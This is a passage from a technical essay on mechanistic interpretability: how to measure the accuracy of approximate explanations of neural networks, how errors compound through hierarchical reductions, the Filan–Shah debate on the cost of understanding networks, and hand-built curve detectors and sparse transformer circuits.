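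Bushnaq and colleagues used the measure for their decomposition, reading the equivalent compute from the training curve of the model they were explaining.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

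They point out that this compares well with the 10% that Gao and colleagues got when replacing only one layer of GPT-4, but acknowledge that the comparison assumes both original models used their training compute about equally well. GPT-4 is a very different model from one with 67 million parameters.

The measure is a useful correction to scores like 98.2% because it doesn't depend on how badly an ablation breaks the model. But it can make a small error look large. An increase in loss of 0.01 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%, yet in the table it is equivalent to removing 17.6% of the training compute. Much of that is because the last part of training lowered the loss only slightly. The measure is also still based on average loss, so the explanation that fails completely on one input in a thousand gets 97%. And a replacement with the same loss as a model trained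 on 10% of the compute may make different mistakes from that model.

### Approximate causal abstraction

None of these measures shows whether an explanation's intermediate steps are approximately right. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, define approximation in a way that can include them. Exact causal abstraction requires its two routes to end in the same state, while Beckers and colleagues allow the two end states to be some distance apart. In our earlier notation,

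error = max over i of d(τ(Solve(Lᵢ)), Solve(H_ω(i))),

where d is the distance between two states of the program. H is an α-approximate abstraction of L if this error is at most α. Setting α to 0 gives back the exact definition.

The researcher chooses d, because the right choice depends on the application. If a model predicts both height and gender, someone interested only in height can give errors about gender a weight of zero. In an explanation of a network, if d gives zero weight to every intermediate value, the program can have all of them wrong as long as its outputs are close.

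Taking the maximum is the strictest option. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages the error over inputs and another that takes the probability that the error is at least β, though both still take the maximum over interventions.

For example, suppose a network runs the tree for the largest of four numbers, but has one imprecise weight. In place of max(c, d), it computes

c + 0.9 ReLU(d − c),

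which is too low by a tenth of the difference whenever d is larger. Everything else is exact. We use whole numbers from 0 to 9 and let d compare only the outputs. The table shows how far the tree's prediction is from the network's output, first in ordinary runs and then when we set max(a, b) to 0 in both.

| Error in the output | Ordinary runs | With max(a, b) set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.087 | 0.165 |
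| Inputs with any error | 20.25% | 45% |
| Inputs with an error of at least 0.5 | 9.05% | 15% |
| Largest | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In ordinary runs, a or b is often the largest number, so the faulty value doesn't reach the output. The intervention removes this protection and nearly doubles the average error. Anyone who states a tolerance therefore needs to say which interventions it covers. The table also shows that a count of exact matches, such as IIA, can be too harsh, because it treats an error of 0.1 the same as an error of 0.9.

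We can often carry out one high-level intervention in many low-level ways. Beckers and colleagues use the example of setting a room to 70°F, which we could in theory do by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, though nobody means that. They therefore let the researcher specify how likely each low-level version is and average over the versions.

The same problem arises in networks. In the plain wiring described earlier, max(a, b) is a weighted sum of three neurons, which is 3 − 0 + 4 when a is 3 and b is 7. Setting the neurons to 1,000, 993 and 0 also gives 7, although no input could make the first two positive at once. If the weight on the first neuron is 1.01 instead of 1, the ordinary values give 7.03, but the impossible ones give 17. The explanation would therefore fail a worst-case tolerance over all settings of the neurons because of a state that no input can produce.

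Errors can also grow between the network and the program that explains it. If we have an exact abstraction and simplify the program so that its predictions change by at most α, the total error is at most α. But if we slightly modify the network and find an exact abstraction of the modified version, the error relative to the original can be much larger than the modification. For example, if the program records only which of two numbers is larger, and they are 5 and 4.99, changing one activation by 0.02 can reverse the answer. Filan's proposal allows slight modifications of the network, and Goh's standard allows rounded weights, so both need a check that these changes have only a small effect on the values the explanation uses.

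Sun and Toneva apply the tolerance only to the output. They call a program an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit if it abstracts the circuit and its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the inputs of the task. They don't assume a distance between intermediate values, because these may be symbols, such as "this name occurs twice", which may have no natural measure of distance. For the network with the imprecise weight, η would have to be at least 0.9 in ordinary runs.

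They also prove bounds on how different the interpretations of two networks must be, and these show what too much approximation costs. One bound has the form

difference between interpretations ≥ (r − s) / (k + 1).

Here r measures how badly a linear function predicts each network's activations from the other's. The slack s is the difference between the networks' outputs plus two errors from describing their layers by simple linear maps. The number k measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect its representations. If r is 0.5, s is 0.3 and k is 1, the interpretations differ by at least 0.1. If s rises to 0.6, the right-hand side is negative, so we can no longer use the bound to conclude that the two networks work differently.

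### Covering fewer inputs more accurately

If 70% of interchange interventions give the predicted output, the explanation could be mostly right or completely misleading. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) address this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* by letting an explanation cover only some of the inputs and measuring how many it can cover at a given accuracy.

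In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly, and then tested in what order it added them. Each candidate program had one intermediate value, such as X + Y. Up to layer 4, programs that kept the numbers separate had high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). By layer 11, only the program whose intermediate value is the full sum fitted. In the layers between, the other programs were all partly right. The full-sum program had perfect IIA in every layer, but it is trivial because it leaves out how the network reaches the sum.

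Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined programs, using different ones for different inputs and the trivial one for the rest. They defined a combination's strength as the share of inputs assigned a nontrivial program. To build a combination, they tested swaps between every pair of inputs. For each program, they collected inputs in order of how well their swaps worked, without letting IIA fall below the chosen threshold. They assigned the largest collection to its program and repeated the procedure on the remaining inputs.

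They also tried this on logical expressions such as NOT (X AND NOT Y), with 64 possible inputs. With the accuracy threshold at 100%, each program covered at most half of the inputs. One combination of programs covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the threshold to 80%, every program covered all the inputs.

Part of this improvement was guaranteed, because the procedure starts with the program that covers the most inputs and then adds others, so a combination covers at least as many inputs as its best member. The size of the gain is still informative, but the researchers used the same swaps to choose the groups of inputs and to measure accuracy on them. The inputs in a group also may have nothing in common. A rule such as "whenever the expression begins with NOT" would help a reader much more than a list of 48 inputs on which a program happens to work.

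The result at 80% shows the risk of a loose tolerance. Random guesses are right half the time on a true-or-false task, so 80% is a weaker standard than it sounds, and here it didn't separate any of the candidates. A hypothesis that covers half of the inputs perfectly may be more useful than one that covers all of them at 80%, provided we can tell which inputs are in that half.

### One strict standard, or a tolerance for each use

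The best argument for a strict standard is that we can't know whether an unexplained remainder is irrelevant until we know what it does. A four-number network might run the tree but return 0 on the single input 7, 3, 1, 9. The tree correctly predicts the output on the other 9,999 of the 10,000 possible inputs, so almost any tolerance for average error would accept it as an explanation. But if somebody planted the exception deliberately, a safety inspector would need to find it.

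A fixed standard also prevents researchers from choosing a tolerance after seeing the results. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares the indirect-object circuits of two versions of a model, one trained normally and one trained adversarially (on deliberately difficult inputs). At a faithfulness score of 85%, both versions needed the same number of edges. At 90% and 95%, the adversarially trained version needed substantially fewer. But a summary across all faithfulness scores, including those too low for a usable circuit, favoured the ordinary version, so a researcher could support either conclusion by choosing the measure.

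The best argument for judging error by an explanation's intended use is that no measure of error is neutral. Even a strict standard has to specify which differences count, on which inputs and under which interventions, and these choices depend on what the explanation is for. An explanation with no differences would be a copy of the network. Beckers and colleagues compare the situation to the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but very useful for understanding and manipulating them. The law would fail a strict standard, along with much worse theories. Nearly every current explanation of a language model would fail too, and the result would not show which ones are close.

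The case for setting the tolerance by use seems stronger to me, because researchers can get the main benefit of a fixed standard by stating the distance, inputs, interventions and threshold before they run the test. Allowing no errors also wouldn't be enough to find the planted exception, since a test on 100 random inputs would still miss it 99% of the time.

The argument about unexplained remainders does show that an explanation made for one use may not be accurate enough for another. For someone who needs the network's answers to within 1, the tree is a good enough account of the network with the imprecise weight. It is not good enough for someone who plans to overwrite max(a, b) and can accept an average error of only 0.1, because the tree meets that tolerance in ordinary runs but fails it after the edit.

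## Reducing each high-level primitive to simpler ones

Filan wanted explanations with many levels, in which each primitive reduces to simpler ones until the pieces are small enough to check by hand. A tolerance for the whole explanation doesn't determine how accurate each piece has to be, because small errors at lower levels can grow as they pass to higher ones.

### What each step has to establish

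Suppose an explanation replaces a primitive with several simpler parts and a diagram of how they connect. The step is sound if two conditions hold:

1. Each part meets its specification on the inputs it will actually receive.
2. Parts that meet their specifications, connected as in the diagram, together meet the specification of the primitive above them.

The first condition is about the network, but the second is only about the specifications, so we can prove it without looking at the weights. Both conditions are necessary. A network may make three comparisons correctly but feed one of them the wrong values, or its diagram may be right although one of the parts does something else.

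The first condition covers only the inputs a part actually receives, but these include errors from earlier parts. Suppose a network finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 9, and its last comparison computes ReLU(s) + ReLU(t − s). This equals max(s, t) only if s isn't negative, which is good enough here because s should never be negative. Now suppose the part that supplies s is accurate only to 0.1 and returns −0.1 when a and b are both 0. If t is 0, the last comparison returns 0.1, although the larger of −0.1 and 0 is 0. Testing the comparison only on whole numbers would miss this error.

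### The largest of four numbers

We can specify the top primitive without mentioning any network. Its output must be at least as large as every input, and equal to one of them. A pairwise maximum has the same specification, but with only two inputs.

The first step reduces the top primitive to the tree max(max(a, b), max(c, d)). The proof of the second condition assumes that all three comparisons meet their specification. The output is then at least as large as max(a, b) and max(c, d), and each of these is at least as large as its own two inputs. The output also equals one of these two maxima, each of which equals one of its inputs. So the tree returns the largest of the four inputs.

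The next step reduces each comparison to one ReLU:

p = a + ReLU(b − a)

q = c + ReLU(d − c)

output = p + ReLU(q − p)

We have already checked the identity behind these lines for every pair of real numbers, so each comparison works on whatever it receives. On 3, 7, 5, 2, p is 7, q is 5, and the output is 7 + ReLU(−2) = 7. Substituting p and q into the last line gives the whole function:

a + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(c + ReLU(d − c) − a − ReLU(b − a))

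This is the same calculation, but few readers would recognise it as a maximum. The intermediate level helps readers understand the formula but does not add accuracy.

The last step is to compare the formula with the network's weights. In the plain wiring with nine neurons, for instance, the neuron for ReLU(q − p) should have a weight of 1 on ReLU(d − c) and a weight of −1 on ReLU(b − a). If the weights match exactly, the reduction is complete.

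Dividing the problem also saves work when we can check the parts only by testing them. For whole numbers from 0 to 9, each comparison can receive 100 different pairs, so testing all three takes 300 runs instead of 10,000. For eight numbers, it takes 700 runs instead of 100 million. Without a proof of the second condition, we would still have to test the whole network.

The second condition can be much harder to prove for other networks than for the tree, as it was for Myrisiotis's network for six numbers. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) shows that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of 12 numbers, where a tree needs four. Each part of these networks has a simple specification, but the researchers had to solve a large system of equations exactly to find a combination that returns the maximum. They checked it with a separate program.

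### How errors add up

Now suppose each pairwise maximum is accurate only to e, meaning that its output is at most e away from the true maximum of whatever it receives. If we change both inputs of a true maximum by at most E, the result changes by at most E. So

error after a comparison ≤ e + the larger of the two incoming errors.

In the tree for four numbers, every input passes through two comparisons, which gives 2e. In the chain, the first two inputs pass through three, which gives 3e.

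| | Tree | Chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four numbers | 2e | 3e |
| Eight numbers | 3e | 7e |
| 1,024 numbers | 10e | 1,023e |

These worst cases occur only when all the errors have their full size and point in the same direction, and the largest number goes through every comparison. If d is clearly the largest of the four, the error is at most e, because d enters the chain only at the last step.

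The bounds can even rank two programs wrongly. Suppose every comparison has the same flaw and computes s + 0.9 ReLU(t − s). For numbers from 0 to 9, a single comparison is off by at most 0.9, so the bounds are 1.8 for the tree and 2.7 for the chain. For the inputs 0, 0, 0 and 9, the tree computes 8.1 and then 7.29, an error of 1.71. But the chain is never off by more than 0.9 on any input, because the comparison with the largest number brings the running value within 0.9 of it, and later comparisons can't lower that value.

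A maximum passes on the errors it receives without enlarging them. Many operations do enlarge them. If two values are each too high by E, for example, their sum is too high by 2E. With primitives that can double the incoming error and add e of their own, the bound after n levels is

e + 2e + 4e + … = (2ⁿ − 1)e.

If each primitive adds an error of up to 0.001 and can double the error it receives, the total error can reach 1.023 after ten levels. If the errors added at each level were random and independent, with a typical size of 0.001, the typical total would still be about 0.59. If each primitive instead halved the error it received, the total would stay below 0.002 at any depth. A primitive's effect on incoming errors can therefore matter more than its own accuracy.

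An error bound also depends on how we divide the calculation. Take a + ReLU(b − a), which equals max(a, b), and suppose a and b are each off by at most E. If we treat the whole expression as one primitive, the output is off by at most E. If we split it into a subtraction, a ReLU and an addition, and add up the errors, we get a bound of 2E for the ReLU term and 3E for the sum. The second bound is too high because it ignores that both terms use the same value of a, whose error partly cancels. A more detailed reduction can therefore give a looser bound for the same network.

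Exact networks can also depend on cancellation. Myrisiotis writes 12 times the maximum of six numbers as twice the sum of six pairwise maxima, with 39 absolute values each added or subtracted. In each absolute value, the sizes of the coefficients add up to 4. If every pairwise maximum is accurate to e and everything else is exact, the simplest bound on the output error is (12e + 39 × 4e)/12 = 14e. A tree with the same inaccurate first layer would be off by at most e. The six-number network's worst case may be below 14e, but proving that would take another argument.

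Some primitives can turn a small error into a different answer. Argmax returns the position of the largest value. Suppose two values are 5.03 and 5.00, and each may be off by 0.02. They could become 5.01 and 5.02, and argmax would then return the wrong position, even though the maximum would be off by only 0.01. So an approximate argmax needs a specification with a margin, such as "return the right position whenever the largest value leads by more than 0.04". We then need to know how often the lead is smaller. For four random numbers between 0 and 10, it's smaller about 1.6% of the time.

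### Measuring composition in a trained network

Errors can also be counted as a share of inputs. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) separates a test of each part from a test of the whole. The first test gives each part of the explanation the network's own earlier state, translated into the explanation's terms, and checks the part's output. The second runs the explanation from the start, so that each part receives the output of the parts before it. If every part fails the first test on at most a share ε of inputs, the explanation fails the second test after i parts on at most a share iε. With ε = 1%, that limit is 10% after ten parts, but after a hundred it reaches 100% and rules nothing out. If each part failed independently on 1% of inputs, about 63% of inputs would fail after a hundred parts.

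Two further tests put the explanation's output back into the network and check whether the final answer changes. The team applied all four tests to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that its variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were 32 possible assignments. The explanation has three parts: the network reads the clauses, 34 neurons test assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active enough.

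The 34 neurons have two descriptions. The simpler one lists assignments that activate each neuron, and the other uses small decision trees. The table gives upper limits from 95% confidence intervals.

| Share of formulas with a mismatch | Decision trees | Simpler version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of the 34 neurons predicted wrongly | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Final answer changed by substituting the first two parts | 1.3% | 0.3% |
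| The same, without strengthening the neurons' signals | 24.9% | 13.5% |

A test of the answer alone would have favoured the version that predicted the neurons less accurately, and so gave a less accurate account of the mechanism. The first row applies a strict standard, since one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. If the neurons failed independently, the 18.2% failure rate would mean an error rate of only about 0.6% per neuron.

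Errors didn't always add up as more parts were substituted. Substituting only the first part changed up to 4.2% of the answers, more than substituting the first two together. The second substitution apparently offset some of the error from the first. Detecting such interactions requires testing the parts together as well as separately.

### Primitives without an independent specification

You can check whether a program sorts by checking that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Neither requirement depends on how a network works, but there is no comparable rule for "detect cats".

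We could use people's judgements as the specification. People agree on most photographs, but a specification also has to cover drawings, lions, toys and cats almost entirely hidden behind a sofa. Suppose two people label 1,000 pictures and disagree on 30. A detector that always agrees with one of them disagrees with the other on 3% of the pictures, so we can't say the detector is accurate to within 1% until we choose whose labels count.

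We could instead define the primitive as whatever the network's detector responds to. The first condition would then hold automatically, because the specification simply describes the part. A description fitted to a part's behaviour has some of the same weakness. Palumbo and colleagues fitted their decision trees to the neurons' activations, so a good match on new formulas shows that the description is accurate, but not that the neurons do what a satisfiability test requires. The researchers had to check separately that the descriptions together covered every satisfiable formula.

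A cat detector in a late layer is also hard to specify because it receives activations, not pictures. To specify it in terms of pictures, we have to rely on everything below it, and to specify it in terms of activations, we need to know what they represent.

In a 2020 discussion, Filan argued that planning is much more likely than image recognition to use crisp algorithms that people can write down mathematically. Even if the reduction has to stop at a perceptual primitive, such as a cat detector, it still shows where the network uses that detector, so researchers know what to test. But the proof then depends on an untested or partly tested assumption that this part detects cats, and an error there affects every primitive above it.

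### Parts that serve several primitives

The reduction is simplest when each piece of the network belongs to one primitive. Superposition breaks this arrangement. Suppose a layer stores three features, with strengths z₁, z₂ and z₃, in only two numbers:

x = z₁ − ½z₂ − ½z₃

y = 0.87z₂ − 0.87z₃

The next layer reads the first feature as ReLU(x). If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the layer reads 1. If only the second or third is present, x is negative and the layer correctly reads 0. But if the first and second are both present with strength 1, x is 0.5, so the layer reads the first feature at half its strength.

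The part therefore meets its specification as long as the features don't occur together. Whether it satisfies our first condition depends on how often they occur together, so we can't check one primitive without knowing about the other two. We can't replace one independently either, because changing x to correct the first feature also changes what later parts read for the second and third.

The satisfiability network has a related problem. It has about as many neurons as there are assignments, but many neurons respond to several assignments, several neurons can respond to the same assignment, and some assignments make a neuron less active. The explanation simplifies a sum of activations to an "or", in which any one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable". In the real network, a single neuron's activation is often too weak, and the answer may depend on moderate activity in several.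 This is probably why the explanation worked well only when the researchers strengthened the signals by setting active neurons to 2, although they counted anything above 0.5 as active.

Treating all the overlapping primitives as one larger piece restores the two conditions, but that piece may be too large to check by hand.

### When there are too many parts to read

There may be more pieces than anyone can follow, even if each has a specification and a place of its own. Wei Dai raised this objection to Filan's 2018 proposal. He guessed that pseudocode for a human-level system trained only for capability would have "so many modules with so many interactions between them" that no team could understand it. He called it "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", using "superintelligence" to mean the training process.

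Dai once rewrote some compression software because he couldn't find a bug in somebody else's version. The new code was easier to understand but significantly slower. He expected a similar trade-off in AI, and thought that training for both capability and readability might be impossible. He suggested using the idea on a few separately trained modules that are especially important for safety.

Filan replied that he hoped to find a fairly simple quantity that training could optimise and that would make networks understandable. He was wary of separate modules because small ones might not combine into a capable system and large ones might be hard to interpret. When another commenter repeated Dai's objection in 2020, Filan said it was plausible that training could be steered towards simple structures, partly because few people had tried. He also believed that intelligence has a relatively simple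 mathematical core, but admitted that his academic training might have biased him.

A hierarchy helps with part of the problem. Suppose each primitive reduces to five others, and the process ends with about a million pieces. A reader can then trace one decision to the bottom by reading about nine short programs, one per level. But checking everything would mean reading roughly 250,000 programs, and the million pieces at the bottom would take 500 working years to check at Filan's limit of an hour each. Reusing the same primitive in many places, as Filan hoped to do, would reduce the work.

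Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, quantified the objection about cost in the 2020 discussion. Training an image classifier cost about $50. He estimated that researchers had spent around ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 a year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the training cost. He listed reasons to lower this ratio, including a factor of two for researchers' time during training, at most two for tuning, and perhaps ten for collecting data, which together would reduce it to 1,250.

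How the ratio changes as networks grow matters more. Shah thought the work of understanding a network would grow at least in proportion to its size, and probably faster, because the modules would be hard to identify. Filan pointed out that training compute also grows faster than network size. From published scaling laws, he estimated that it rises with the number of parameters to the power 1.6, though he wasn't sure the inference was valid. Shah found the estimate reasonable.

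With that exponent, a network with 1,000 times as many parameters costs about 63,000 times as much to train. If the cost of understanding it grows 1,000-fold, the ratio of understanding cost to training cost falls by a factor of 63. If the cost of understanding grows with the square of the number of parameters, the ratio rises by a factor of 16. Neither of them had data on which growth rate is closer to the truth.

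The estimate also assumes mostly human labor. Huang and colleagues have since automated the extraction of short programs from small transformers, and language models can write candidate explanations for attention heads. This makes explanations easier to produce, but they still have to be checked. Filan didn't want machine learning systems to do the interpreting unless people had already made those systems transparent. That rule could be relaxed for the system that proposes the reduction, because the two conditions can be checked without trusting it, though checking a primitive like "detect cats" is harder.

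Shah also worried that capable systems may use concepts that people lack, and that abstractions tend to leak, meaning that details they leave out still affect the result. Programmers write bugs even in code they understand completely. Filan replied that if a module differs from its description, one can train it to fit the description better. He hoped the remaining errors in separately retrained modules would be uncorrelated and would reduce performance rather than cause a disaster. Shah expected this to work poorly, because perhaps every description leaks.

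Nobody understands a laptop down to every gate, but Filan, in his argument with Shah, considered that acceptable as long as the manufacturer understands the subsystems and how they combine. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because engineers build laptops from parts that already have specifications. Shah noted that a network trained as a whole is more like a laptop that fell out of the sky.

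### Explaining one part fully or the whole roughly

An explanation has to leave something out, since nobody can read everything. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, a forum post, distinguishes two ways to do this. A subset explanation describes part of the network fully, like one chapter of a book. A quotient explanation describes the whole network roughly, like a summary of the book. In mathematics, a quotient of a set groups together elements that one chooses not to distinguish.

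The post suggests, as an intuition with exceptions, that subset explanations predict the exact output on some inputs, while quotient explanations predict the output less precisely on all of them. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, a subset explanation might cover only max(a, b). It predicts the exact output whenever c and d are 0, which is true of 100 of the 10,000 possible inputs. A quotient explanation might predict only that the output is at least 5 if any input is. It applies to all 10,000 inputs but never gives the exact answer.

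The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is a subset explanation, and "early layers detect simple features, which later layers combine into objects" is a quotient explanation of an image classifier. According to the post, most research aims to find subset explanations. The post recommends combining the two kinds, for example by dividing a network into modules and studying each in detail. Researchers can then work on the modules in parallel, and one who suspects that a module performs a search will find its neurons easier to interpret.

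Filan's reduction needs both a quotient, which is the top-level program, and subsets, which are the reductions of individual primitives. Our two conditions are requirements on how these fit together. We learn little about the network from studying one module in detail if we don't know what inputs it receives, and a rough plan of the modules is only a guess until someone has checked what each one does.

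A commenter on the post argued that the comparison can be reversed, because a small part of a network acts as a simple filter on many different inputs, while a high-level model is valid only for some. This is a fair warning about rough descriptions of a whole network. Each has limits that somebody needs to find and state, even if it seems to cover every input.

### Compositional interpretability

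In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to define a good decomposition formally. They separate a network's wiring diagram from what each box in the diagram computes. An interpretation assigns each box a description, which must be detailed enough to reconstruct the box's function to within a tolerance ε. The description "a mathematical function" is true of a box but not detailed enough to meet this requirement.

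They argue that reconstructing each component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is right if ε is zero. Otherwise, errors can build up from one component to the next. Their definition is a good version of our first condition, but a user would have to add a bound on how the errors combine.

Among decompositions that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description:

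total length = wiring + functions of the boxes + difficulty of interpreting them

Dividing a box into simpler ones lengthens the first term and shortens the second. The worked example is a classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 features. It uses 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 for each weight.

| Decomposition | Wiring | Functions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
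| Separate animal and colour boxes that share an earlier step | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| The same, without the shared step feeding the colour box | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

The last version is shorter and easier to understand, provided that the colour box really made no use of the shared step.

We can apply the same count to the largest of four numbers from 0 to 9. A single box needs a lookup table of 10,000 outputs, or 80,000 bits, plus 96 bits for the box and its five wires. The tree has three boxes and seven wires, which take 160 bits. All three boxes are the same pairwise maximum, so we describe its table of 100 outputs only once, in 800 bits. The total is 960 bits instead of 80,096, which is a good reason to prefer the tree to the single box if both are faithful. But the chain also has three boxes and seven wires, so its total is 960 bits too, and we can decide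 between the tree and the chain only by testing the network.

The third term, the difficulty of interpretation, depends on the reader. To avoid measuring it, Gauderis and colleagues choose a code in which the decompositions they expect people to understand are also the shortest. They call the belief behind this choice "explanatory optimism" and acknowledge that it's a conjecture. They also cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into simple functions, each with few inputs, whose number grows polynomially with the size of the problem. That doesn't answer Dai, because a polynomial number of parts can easily be too many for a person to read.

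The paper's comparison of existing methods shows a dilemma. Some methods, such as ordinary transcoders, require every part of the explanation to match one component of the network, so they can't capture a mechanism that spans several components. Methods that only require the outputs of the whole to match can capture such mechanisms, but the parts of their explanations need not correspond to anything in the original network. The paper provides terms for describing this choice and a way to measure one side of it. It doesn't test the measure on a trained network, so we don't yet know whether shorter decompositions are easier for people to understand.

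### Rebuilding the network from its description

A more practical proposal, from a reading group on AI alignment, is to build new network parts that match their descriptions instead of proving that existing parts do. Researchers would first train an ordinary network and use automated tools to describe its components. They would then train a small model for each description, using examples labelled by people. One model might learn to recognise edges, and a later one might take the positions of windows, wheels and a car body and output the car's position. Researchers would then connect these models into a network whose description is correct by construction, as long as each model has learned to imitate the labels.

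This approach uses people's answers to a stated question as the specification for "detect cats." It doesn't show that the description was true of the original network, but that matters less if developers deploy the rebuilt one, as Filan preferred.

Choosing the size of the parts is difficult. If each part does something as simple as a logical "and", the rebuilt network should perform well, but its description won't show what the network does overall. Larger parts make the overall plan easier to follow, but people may be unable to describe each part accurately or compute its function themselves. Building a small model for every part would also greatly increase the number of parameters.

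The proposal therefore includes compromises. Researchers could rebuild only the parts they understand, put them back into the network, retrain the rest, and repeat. Retraining should recover some of the lost performance, but it also changes the inputs that the rebuilt parts receive, so the first condition needs checking again after every round. The rest of the network might also learn to bypass the rebuilt parts. For example, if we install an exact max(a, b) in a four-number network and retrain everything else, the other neurons could compute all the answers from the raw inputs without using the installed max.

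Another suggestion is to train one large network to imitate the assembled one, because the imitation would run faster. Researchers could still run the assembled network on any example they wanted to check. But the faster network would be newly trained, so there would be no guarantee that it worked by the same mechanism.

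## Pieces small enough to read by hand

Researchers have rebuilt one part of the trained image classifier InceptionV1 from a description of that part, writing the weights themselves. The part was a family of ten curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves in a different orientation. OpenAI has since trained language models with very few connections to try to make their pieces readable.

### Curve detectors from a Python program

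*Curve Detectors*, an article from the same series as "Zoom In", explains why curves make a good test case. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons in a network track meaningful properties of images, but most accepted that first-layer neurons detect edges, and a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. Artificial curves are also simple to generate, so researchers can test a detector on as many as they like.

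In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds its curve detectors. Early layers combine edges into lines, and later ones combine lines and rough curves into the final curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect smaller shapes lying along the shape it detects.

A simplified detector for an arch shows the idea:

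ReLU(left + top + right − 2)

Here "left" is 1 if a line slopes upwards on the left side of the arch, "top" is 1 if there is a flat line at the top, and "right" is 1 if a line slopes downwards on the right. Each is 0 otherwise. A complete arch gives 1. A straight horizontal line gives 0 because it matches only at the top. To detect an arch lying on its side, we rotate the positions and slopes and keep the same weights.

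InceptionV1's detectors are rotated copies of nearly the same neuron. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but Rohin Shah estimated that this repetition reduces the amount to understand about fifty-fold, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 weights.

Olah then wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to this account, without looking at the original weights. The program set up hundreds of neurons over five layers. Cammarata and colleagues compared the two sets of detectors on artificial curves with a range of radii and orientations, and the hand-written detectors responded approximately like the originals. The hand-written detectors worked less well with colours and textures.

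In one respect, this is a harder test than ablation, which doesn't use the researchers' description. Here the researchers set the weights from their description, so a serious mistake in it would have produced a bad detector. But similar responses to curves only show that the behaviour matches, and another design might have produced them too. The evidence about the mechanism comes from the researchers having read the design from the original weights.

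Drawn curves are also much simpler than photographs. Olah has said that hand-written weights can be spliced into the original network in place of the part they explain. This tests whether later layers can use the replacement, and detectors that handle textures badly may do worse in that test than on drawn curves.

The account describes the circuit neuron by neuron, so it may be incomplete. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. A replacement for the ten best-known curve neurons could therefore miss part of what the network represents about curves.

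### Training a transformer with few connections

Language models rarely have circuits this tidy, partly because each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections while training small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each location.

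One component stayed dense. It is a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task. Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node is one neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or one place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

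The search, called pruning, gives each node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

where c is the penalty for each node. A node that is off keeps its average value over the training text, so this is mean ablation. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. After pruning, the researchers also rescaled and shifted the final logits to improve the fit, and they were unsure whether this is justified in general.

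### Nine connections that close a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for choosing the right mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

| Step | Edges | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening mark | 4 | Each neuron reads two numbers in the residual stream, one for each kind of mark |
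| The neurons write their results | 2 | One result is positive for either mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one |
| A later attention head reads the results | 2 | The key reads the first result and the value reads the second |
| The head writes to the last token's position | 1 | It copies the value there, which favours the matching closing mark |

The head's query needs no edge because it is roughly constant. The key makes the head attend to the opening mark, and the value carries information about which kind of mark it is.

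We can check the attention step by hand with made-up numbers. Suppose the opening mark gets a score of 8 and each of 50 other tokens gets 0. The opening mark then receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 50), or 98%, of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98. With 255 other tokens, the output is still 0.92 or −0.92. But if the text contained one opening mark of each kind and both got the same score, their values would cancel and the head would output 0. Gao and colleagues say they are confident of the mechanism only on the prompts in their task.

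They tested the claim about the query by holding the query constant across all the training text. The resulting increase in loss was 18% of the increase from setting the query to zero, so the constant accounts for most, but not all, of what the query does. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others don't.

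OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a less technical account, describes these connections as sufficient for the task, because they still perform it when the rest of the model is removed, and necessary, because the model fails without them. Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 was harder to test this way because backup heads took over when the researchers removed the main ones.

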